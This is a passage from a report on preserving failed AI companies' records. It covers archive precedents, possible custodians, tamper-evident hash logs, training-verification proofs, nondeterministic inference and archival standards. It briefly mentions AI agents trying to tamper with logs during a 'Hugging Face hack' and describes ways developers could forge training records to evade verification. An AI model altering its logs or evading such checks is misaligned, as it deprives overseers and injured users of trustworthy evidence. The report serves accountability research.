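The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a simpler rule for laboratories that test the safety of drugs and chemicals on animals or in test tubes. If such a laboratory goes out of business, its raw data, documents and specimens go to the archive of the study's sponsor, usually the company that paid for it, and someone must notify the FDA in writing. The FDA adopted the rule in 1978, after inspectors found fabricated results at Industrial Bio-Test, one of the largest contract laboratories in the country.

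This works because a drug company needs the data to get its product approved, and the FDA can inspect the company's archive. It also costs little, since the company already has an archive. However, the required retention period can be short, sometimes ending only two years after the FDA approves the product. Under a similar rule for AI, a failed evaluator's test records would go to the developer whose model it had tested. The developer doesn't need approval to sell the model, and would have an incentive to discard embarrassing results. A regulator or a university would be a safer place for the records.

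### How lawsuits built the tobacco archive

In 1994 an anonymous sender mailed about 4,000 pages of internal papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The papers showed that the company had known for decades that nicotine was addictive. Brown & Williamson sued to get them back and lost, and in 1995 the university's library put them online.

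Most of the collection came from litigation. When Minnesota settled its case against the tobacco industry in 1998, the companies had to open a depository in Minneapolis with tens of millions of pages produced as evidence. British American Tobacco had to open another near its lawyers' storage site in Guildford, England, but the company ran that one itself, and researchers complained for years about restricted visits and slow copying. A national settlement later in 1998 required the companies to publish their documents on websites, though only for a limited time.

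UCSF copied the material before those duties could run out. The American Legacy Foundation, an anti-smoking group created with money from the national settlement, gave $15 million in 2001 for a permanent library. In effect, the industry paid for the archive, but through a foundation it didn't control. The library now holds more than 14 million tobacco documents, and anyone can search their full text for free, without registering. Researchers have used them in more than a thousand publications, on subjects from cigarette design to the industry's funding of friendly scientists.

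UCSF and Johns Hopkins University opened a similar archive of opioid industry documents in 2021. It holds several million, many of which companies gave up under settlements or bankruptcy plans. About 1.4 million came from Mallinckrodt, a maker of opioid painkillers that went bankrupt in 2020. The consulting firm McKinsey had to release documents about its opioid work under a settlement with the states. Staff remove patients' details before publishing the documents.

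The largest addition should come from Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin and filed for bankruptcy in September 2019. The Supreme Court rejected its first bankruptcy plan in 2024 because the plan shielded the company's owners, the Sackler family, from lawsuits. A judge approved a new plan in November 2025. It requires more than 30 million documents to become public, including some that Purdue could have withheld as legally privileged. Purdue had enough money to keep its files for the more than six years between the filing and the approval, but a chatbot start-up would not.

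These archives are most useful for showing who at the company knew about a problem, which technical records show least well. The heart patient's family, for example, could search them for an engineer's warning about medical advice. But the archives depend on a plaintiff who insists on publication, and a family that needs money for medical bills may well accept a confidential settlement instead. State attorneys general are better placed to insist. Kentucky, which is still suing Character Technologies, could ask for staff messages and test results to go to a university as part of any settlement.

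Neither archive is a model for chats or weights, because both work by publishing what they hold.

### Rescuing business archives in the UK

British archivists set up a Crisis Management Team for Business Archives in 2009, during a wave of company failures. Its members come from professional bodies and national archives. When a company with a notable history fails, they contact the administrator or liquidator, find out where the historical records are and who owns them, and look for an archive that will take them. The team has no legal powers and depends on goodwill.

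The team's best-known case is Thomas Cook, the travel company that collapsed in September 2019 after 178 years. The company kept a historical collection of brochures, travel guides, posters and staff magazines in Peterborough, and employed an archivist who could explain it. The team brought interested archives together, and the official receiver agreed to a transfer. The collection went to the county record office in Leicestershire, where the company's founder had organized his first railway excursion in 1841.

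An AI start-up's records would be much harder to rescue than Thomas Cook's. The start-up would have no archivist, its records would sit on rented servers that might be shut off within weeks, and no county would claim them as local heritage. Even at Thomas Cook, archivists mostly saved historical material that the company had chosen to collect, whereas someone investigating why a customer received bad advice in 2018 would have needed the ordinary business files.

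A company's failure can put a museum's collection at risk even when a separate body owns the museum. The pottery maker Wedgwood's museum belonged to a charitable trust, but a few museum staff were in the group pension scheme. After the group collapsed in 2009, pension law made the trust liable for the scheme's entire deficit of about £134 million. A court ruled in 2011 that the collection could be sold to help pay, and donors had to raise £15.75 million to keep it together. A custodian of AI records should therefore share no staff, debts or pension scheme with the companies it serves.

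### Who could hold AI records

Any custodian needs the right to receive the records, enough security to keep them safe, funding that outlasts the retention period, and independence from both the company and whichever government is in power. To replay an incident, it must also be able to run the model.

| Candidate | Legal authority | Security | Money | Independence | Running models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
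| National archives | Strong for government records; private ones mostly by gift | Good, including for secret files | Public budget | Depends on the government | Little experience |
| UK AI Security Institute | Relies on companies' cooperation | Probably good | Public budget, tied to current policy | Weak when its own tests are in question | Strong |
| University | None of its own, but settlements can name it | Good enough for documents, not for leading models' weights | Grants and settlements | Good, unless AI companies fund it | Small models; large ones on rented machines |
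| Software Heritage | Collects what is already public | Built for public material | Sponsors | Good | None |
| Internet Archive | Collects mostly public material | Poor record | Donations and service fees | Good, but often in court | Very little |

National archives plan in centuries, unlike the other institutions on this list, but their leadership can change suddenly. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the US National Archives, and the secretary of state took over as acting archivist. Such a change would worry anyone whose chats the archives held, and anyone investigating a company close to the administration.

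The UK AI Security Institute has the best technical skills, as it showed by replaying the Mythos 5 attacks, but those attacks happened during its own test. If it had been the only custodian, it would have held nearly all the evidence about its own mistake. Its purpose may also shift with politics. The British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in 2025, and the American equivalent became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later.

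A university could run a large model if it had the money. The four-terabyte model priced earlier would need at least 21 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, which in practice means three eight-chip servers. If renting a chip costs $4 an hour, a week of tests on all 24 chips would cost about $16,000. A university could afford that for an occasional investigation, but rented servers would be unsuitable for a leading developer's weights.

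Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive started by the French research institute Inria, has collected more than 20 billion source code files from public websites. It identifies each file by a hash, so it would be well suited to preserving the open-source programs that run models. The Internet Archive, known for its copies of old web pages, already preserves many companies' published policies and system prompts. The Internet Archive should not hold private chats, because hackers stole data on 31 million of its user accounts in 2024 and it has spent years fighting publishers and record companies over copyright.

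For the weights of the most capable models, the US Department of Energy's national laboratories may be better than any of these. They guard nuclear secrets and have some of the world's fastest computers. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, so at least one developer has accepted having its weights in a government laboratory. However, an injured family or a foreign researcher would find it hard to get access to anything held there, and the government may be a customer of the company under investigation.

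Splitting the records among several custodians seems more workable than finding one suited to all of them. A secure laboratory could hold the encrypted weights and run tests that others design. A university could hold system prompts, test results and any staff messages released under a settlement. Chats would stay under a court's control, with the decryption key divided among several parties. Any institution could hold public code and policies. An investigation would then have to reassemble the records, so every custodian would need the same list of model versions and dates.

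The candidates in the table are weakest on legal authority, and none of them can fix that alone. A preservation package like the one Ku and Siddiqui proposed in 2026 still needs a recipient that is legally required to accept it. The patient-records rule in US bankruptcies lets federal agencies refuse the records, and the EU leaves each member state to decide who holds a failed provider's documents. ATF has neither problem, because the statute names the recipient and sets a 30-day deadline. A rule for AI records could also name a recipient and set a deadline, but it should require the handover before the servers are shut down.

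### Would staff write less down?

The usual objection to compulsory archives is that people will stop writing messages if they expect strangers to read them. An engineer who doubts a model's medical advice might raise the concern in person instead of by email. The archive would then preserve less evidence than the company used to create, and safety might also suffer because colleagues on other teams would not see the warning.

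There is good evidence for the objection that a compulsory archive would lead companies to destroy records or avoid creating them, and some of it comes from the tobacco archive. In a 1985 memo, a Brown & Williamson lawyer described a plan to remove sensitive research from the files as "deadwood", and advised that nobody in the department make notes or lists of what was removed. In the 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, Judge Amit Mehta remarked on how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. Both companies acted out of fear of ordinary lawsuits, without facing a compulsory archive, so it is unclear how much an archive would add to the problem.

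Aviation has for decades protected people who report safety problems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a program in 1975 for pilots to report mistakes and near misses, but pilots were wary of reporting to the agency that could take away their licenses. In 1976 the FAA transferred the program to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to its database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty if no crime or accident was involved. NASA has received more than two million reports.

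AI companies' staff could have a similar channel, run by a body that neither regulates nor funds their employers. It would collect warnings that nobody would otherwise put in writing. Such reports are poor evidence in a particular case. After NASA removes the identifying details, a report can show that a type of error keeps happening, but not which airline knew about it. The heart patient's family would learn that engineers somewhere had worried about medical advice, which would not be enough to prove that this company was careless.

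Cockpit voice recorders are a closer parallel to a sealed archive. Pilots cannot opt out of being recorded, and they objected to the recorders for much the same reasons that engineers would object to an archive of their messages. US law lets crash investigators use the recordings but forbids them to release the audio to the public, and a court that orders disclosure in a lawsuit must keep it confidential. Pilots kept talking because flying an airliner requires it. Engineers have more choice about what they put in writing, so their willingness to keep writing things down would depend more on the legal protection.

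The objection applies to only some of the records. Software writes inference logs, tool-use logs and version histories automatically, even when staff are wary of creating records. FTX's change log survived although people at the company avoided writing things down. A compulsory archive could start with these automatic records and leave staff messages to litigation holds. Safety tests fall in between, because a company that has to archive every test could decide to run fewer of them. A duty to keep test results would therefore also need a duty to carry out the tests.

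## Keeping old records trustworthy and old models runnable

An institution that accepts a failed company's records must be able to show years later that nobody altered them, and it must be able to run the company's models. Detecting an altered log takes few resources, and cryptographers developed the basic method in the early 1990s. Running an old model is harder because it depends on software and chips that go out of use.

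### Detecting an altered log

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a chat of any length into a 32-byte hash. Changing one letter of the chat produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same hash. Hashes offer little protection if the company stores them beside the chats, since anyone who can change a chat can also replace its hash.

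A log is harder to rewrite if each hash also covers the one before it:

- Hash 1 = SHA-256(entry 1)
- Hash 2 = SHA-256(hash 1, entry 2)
- Hash 3 = SHA-256(hash 2, entry 3)

Someone who changes entry 1 in a hash chain has to recompute every later hash. A computer can do this for a billion short entries within hours, so the chain is useful only if somebody outside the company holds a recent hash, which a forged chain wouldn't match. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explains that chaining protects the entries made before a break-in. For example, when agents tried to tamper with logs during the Hugging Face hack, a hash sent to an outsider an hour earlier would have exposed changes to any entry made before then.

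Checking one old entry in a chain means following every later link, which a Merkle tree avoids. The company hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single value, called the root, is left. In a log of eight entries, proving that entry 3 belongs takes three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. Anyone can combine these with entry 3 and check whether the result matches the root.

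A proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, a proof for a log of a billion entries takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. A trillion entries would need 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. Practical designs add some overhead. *Right to History* (2026) cites one that needed 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events. The whole tree for a billion entries contains about two billion hashes and takes up 64 gigabytes, which would cost less than $10 to store for ten years at the prices used earlier.

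The company could send each day's root to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the date and time. RFC 3161, an internet standard, sets the format. The service never sees the chats. The company should also publish the root in several places, so that it can't show one version to a regulator and another to a plaintiff. Certificate Transparency, a system for websites' security certificates, already uses public logs of this kind and lets outsiders check that a newer version of the log contains the older one unchanged.

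Publication outside the company matters because the company may be the defendant. *Agent Flight Recorder* makes this point about Amazon's CloudTrail, which adds hashes to cloud logs but requires users to trust Amazon as the operator, and that trust is not enough when Amazon is a party to the dispute.

A chatbot app could also save the 960-byte proof on the user's phone with each conversation. Three years later, the heart patient's family could then show that their copy of the chat was in the company's log, even if the company and its servers were gone. Besides the proof, they would need the exact text of the chat and the published root.

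A company that erases a chat at a user's request can keep the chat's hash, so the proofs for all other chats still work. To stop anyone from confirming a guessed message, the company should mix a random value into each hash and delete that value with the text.

### What a hash cannot prove

A hash can't show that an entry was true when the company made it, and a timestamp proves only that the text existed by a certain date. If the software logged a milder reply than the one the patient saw, the hash tree would protect the false version just as well.

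Hashes can't show that the log is complete, either. Numbering the entries makes it possible to detect that someone later removed one from the middle, but not that the software never recorded a conversation. Someone could also delete the most recent entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. An investigator would notice this only by comparing the chain with a later hash held elsewhere. Anthropic's fourth incident was in transcripts that its scan had missed, and intact hashes on the transcripts it did scan would not have revealed it. The best check on omissions is a log kept by someone else, such as the owner of a website that an agent visited.

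Hash functions also become less secure over time. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function that many systems still used. A custodian that plans to keep records for decades has to hash and timestamp them again with a newer function before anyone breaks the old one.

### Proving how a model was trained

A developer can hash its training records in the same way. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that records the documents used in each training step and a fingerprint of the resulting weights. The ledger shows that nobody has changed the records since they were entered, but not that the training happened as described. A developer could leave a pirated dataset out of the ledger and train on it anyway.

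Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues published in 2021, tries to close this gap. The developer saves the weights at regular points during training, with the data and settings used in between. A verifier picks some of these stretches, repeats the training from the saved weights, and checks that the result is close to the next saved version:

distance(saved weights at step t+1, repeated weights at step t+1) ≤ ε

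The tolerance ε is necessary because repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same numbers. According to *SciCheck* (2026), later researchers constructed false logs that pass this check and take fewer resources to produce than honest training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) therefore requires developers to commit to their data and procedure before they start, so they can't invent a history afterwards.

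Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, developed a way to do such checks with much less computation. At every training step, their software adds a hash of the data and a small fingerprint of the weights to a signed hash chain. It repeats a random 1% of the steps to check that the declared procedure produces the recorded result. Someone can later use the resulting certificate to check whether a particular text was in the training data.

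If the software checks each step with a probability of 1%, the chance of missing all k false steps is about 0.99ᵏ. It would miss a single false step 99% of the time, all of 100 false steps 37% of the time, and all of 500 less than 1% of the time. The method is therefore good at detecting a hidden dataset but could miss a single bad document.

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the main tests, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The software detected nearly all attempts to swap, add or remove enough text to plant harmful behavior in a model. An earlier statistical method, which looks for signs that a model has recently seen certain data, could not reliably detect added text. The researchers also tried to alter a finished 100-million-parameter model without changing its fingerprint, but every altered version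 they plotted failed the check.

The fast version has a serious weakness for use in court because it relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computers. The researchers assume the developer can't copy, change or imitate this program, but a large AI company accused of hiding data would have the skill and the motive to try. The largest model they tested also had only about a thousandth as many parameters as the two-trillion-parameter model priced earlier. If the overhead stayed at 19% at that scale, it would add $19 million to a $100 million training run.

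Zero-knowledge proofs don't need such a program. They prove mathematically that someone carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the weights or the data. But the developer has to account for every intermediate value. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the slower end, a run of 10,000 steps that normally takes about 40 minutes would take almost 29 days to prove.

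*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this overhead by proving how a model performs instead of how the developer trained it. The developer first commits to the weights, and an auditor then chooses the test questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. Proving the main calculations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token text, and checking the proof took less than half a second. A custodian could use this method to convince a court that test results came from the deposited model without revealing the weights. However, the proof covers a copy with rounded weights, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

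| Method | What it can show | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Sampled steps lead from one saved version to the next | Storing many versions and repeating some steps | Cheap forgeries |
| *Training Witnesses* | The declared data and steps very probably produced the model | Up to 19% more time, at 2 billion parameters | The developer might break the disguised program |
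| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | Every step ran as declared | About 1,000 times the training time | Too slow for large training runs |
| *zkLLMPoT* | How a particular model performs on an auditor's test | About two minutes for a short text, at 13 billion parameters | Shows nothing about the training |

Only *zkLLMPoT* can help with a model whose developer kept no special records during training. None of the methods can show that a developer had permission to use its data.

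Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a particular model produced a logged reply, which a hash can't do. Xia and colleagues cite a system that needed more than 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model through 2,048 tokens. A newer one, Attestable, handled 53 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model. Its proofs are 4.4 to 7.9 mebibytes, thousands of times the size of a typical reply. Storing chats costs little, but attaching a proof to each one would make it expensive.

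### What a retired model needs besides its weights

Investigators who want to know how a retired model behaved need everything that stood between the user and the weights:

| Component | What it does | What happens without the right version |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Turns text into the numbered tokens the model works with | The numbers stand for the wrong pieces of text, and the output is nonsense |
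| Inference code | Carries out the model's calculations | The model doesn't run, or runs with small errors that are hard to notice |
| System prompt and conversation format | Gives the developer's instructions and marks who wrote what | The model behaves like a different product |
| Settings | Control randomness, reply length and the amount of reasoning | Dangerous replies become more or less frequent |
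| Safety filters | Block or replace some requests and replies | Tests show what the model wrote, which may differ from what users saw |
| Tools and stored memories | Supply search results, files and facts about the user | Nobody can recreate the information the model had |
| Suitable chips | Run the calculations fast enough | Tests take far longer, or need rewritten code |

Small errors in the inference code are the most dangerous because custodians are less likely to notice them than errors that produce nonsense. The restored model may write fluent text but give bad medical advice more or less often than the original did.

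A custodian may depend on one chip supplier to run an old model. The developer may have written its code for Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which most customers rent. If the supplier retires that generation of chips, the custodian has to adapt the code to run on others. The developer's engineers could do this much more easily than a university library could, but they will probably have left.

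### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Even a perfectly restored model may not repeat an old reply. Most of the variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token (a word or part of a word). At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer.

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting that should in theory make its answers identical. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model, gave 80 different answers when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York"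 and eight as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result:

- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. When the batch size changes, the chips may add the same numbers in a different order. The resulting differences in the sum are normally tiny, but they can determine which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. The patient's answer could therefore depend slightly on how many other people were using the chatbot at that moment.

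Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvements. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the team behind SGLang, widely used software for running models, adopted the same approach.

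The penalty can be larger on a busy server. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed exact repetition slowed the whole batch by 56%. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured losses of up to 74% and recovered part of them. Its system processes each new prompt alone, then fills the batch with dummy entries so its size never changes while the model writes its replies. The system was 15% to 324% faster than the earlier method on three large models. It works badly when few people are using the server, because most of the batch is then dummy entries.

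### Exact replay and statistical testing

An exact replay reproduces the original reply token by token. It can authenticate a log, because a long reply that matches exactly almost certainly came from that model. But Zhao and colleagues promise an identical reply only if the weights, settings, chips and software are the same and the model is divided among the chips in the same way. If the temperature was above zero, the custodian also needs the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices.

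These conditions rule out exact replay for most existing logs. *LLM-42* notes that companies mainly use exactly repeatable inference for debugging and verification. If the patient's chatbot ran on ordinary software, an investigator would have to recreate the batch size at every token, which few companies are likely to record. A mismatch between the replay and the log would therefore not show that the log was false.

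The custodian can make a weaker check by feeding the logged reply back into the model and calculating how probable each token was. Small rounding errors hardly affect the result. A sentence that someone wrote by hand and inserted later would probably contain several very unlikely tokens. The check wouldn't detect a forger who ran the model repeatedly until it produced the desired reply.

Statistical testing measures how often a kind of reply occurs, as in the UK AI Security Institute's repeated runs of its hacking incident. The model doesn't have to repeat its replies exactly, so this testing can still work on new chips and with rewritten code. But the custodian has to know whether moving the model changed its behavior.

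Suppose that before the company closed, the model gave dangerous advice in 30 of 1,000 runs, and that on new chips it does so in 42 of 1,000. The difference is 1.2 percentage points. If the true rate is the same in both tests, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2 × 0.036 × 0.964 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0083, or 0.83 percentage points

The difference is about 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 15% of the time. The custodian therefore can't tell whether the move changed the model. With 10,000 runs on each system and the same two rates, the difference would be about 4.6 standard errors, which chance alone would be very unlikely to produce. The custodian has to run the larger test before the old system shuts down, because nobody can add runs later.

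### The archivists' standard

Archivists have a general model for keeping digital records usable, the Open Archival Information System (OAIS). Space agencies developed it through the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), and the current edition is ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025). "Open" refers to how the standard is developed, so an OAIS archive can keep its holdings sealed. In the standard, "long term" means long enough for changes in technology to matter, which for AI models may be only a few years.

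OAIS treats a file as useless on its own. The archive has to store it with whatever a future reader needs to understand it, and with five kinds of supporting information. In a draft of the current edition, CCSDS (2020) defines these kinds. For the heart patient's chat they might be:

- **Provenance:** which server the chat came from, and who has held it since
- **Context:** the model version, that day's system prompt and the related safety tests
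- **Reference:** the conversation's number
- **Fixity:** its hash and timestamp, to show that nobody has altered it
- **Access rights:** who may open it, and on what authority

The draft also requires that users can understand the material without help from "named individuals". An AI company's records will often not meet this requirement. For example, if staff logged a filter as "the March fix", only people who worked there at the time would know what they meant.

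Archives are supposed to set goals they can test. One of the draft's examples is being able to process a dataset and get the expected results, which the archive can compare with results from the day the material arrived. For a model, this means storing a set of prompts with thousands of replies and rerunning the prompts at intervals. Working software is harder to preserve than information, according to the draft, so the archive should also keep a plain description of the model's design that programmers could use to write new inference code.

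### The upkeep

Stored copies can get damaged, so an archive needs several and has to check them. Suppose each of three copies has a 2% chance of damage each year. If nobody checks them for ten years, each has an 18% chance of damage, and the chance that all three are damaged is 0.6%. If the archive compares their hashes every year and replaces any bad copy, the record is lost only if all three are damaged in the same year, which has about a 0.008% chance of happening over ten years. As with split keys, this assumes that damage to each copy is independent.

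Reading a four-terabyte model to check it takes about five and a half hours at 200 megabytes a second, and the custodian may also have to pay retrieval fees. If the file is encrypted, the custodian also has to confirm now and then that the keyholders can still open it.

Migration means converting files to a newer format before the old one becomes unreadable. This complicates their use as evidence, because a converted file has a different hash even if every word is the same. The archive should therefore keep the original, record how it converted the file, and hash both versions. Converting a model's weights needs more care. Copying the same numbers into a new type of file does no harm, but storing them with fewer digits to save space creates a slightly different model.

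Emulation runs the original software unchanged inside a program that imitates the old machine. This works well for 1990s office software because modern computers are much faster than the machines they imitate. A large AI model needs some of the fastest chips available, so imitating those chips in software would be extremely slow for many years.

Rewriting the inference code for other hardware is more practical. In the worst case, the custodian could use an ordinary server with enough memory to hold the model. If the server read 500 gigabytes a second and needed all four terabytes of weights for each token, it would produce one token every eight seconds. A 300-token reply would take 40 minutes, which is too slow for a chatbot service but acceptable for a court. Many large models use only part of their weights for each token, so they would run faster, and the server could process many test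 runs at once. The rewritten code would do some sums in a different order, so the custodian would lose exact replay and have to rely on statistical tests.

All of this requires staff who notice in time that a chip, file format or piece of software is about to become unavailable. ISO added a "Preservation Watch" function to its archiving standard for this purpose in 2025. The standard also covers handing records over to another archive, since the custodian may close too. The new archive would then use the hashes and test prompts to check that everything arrived and still works.
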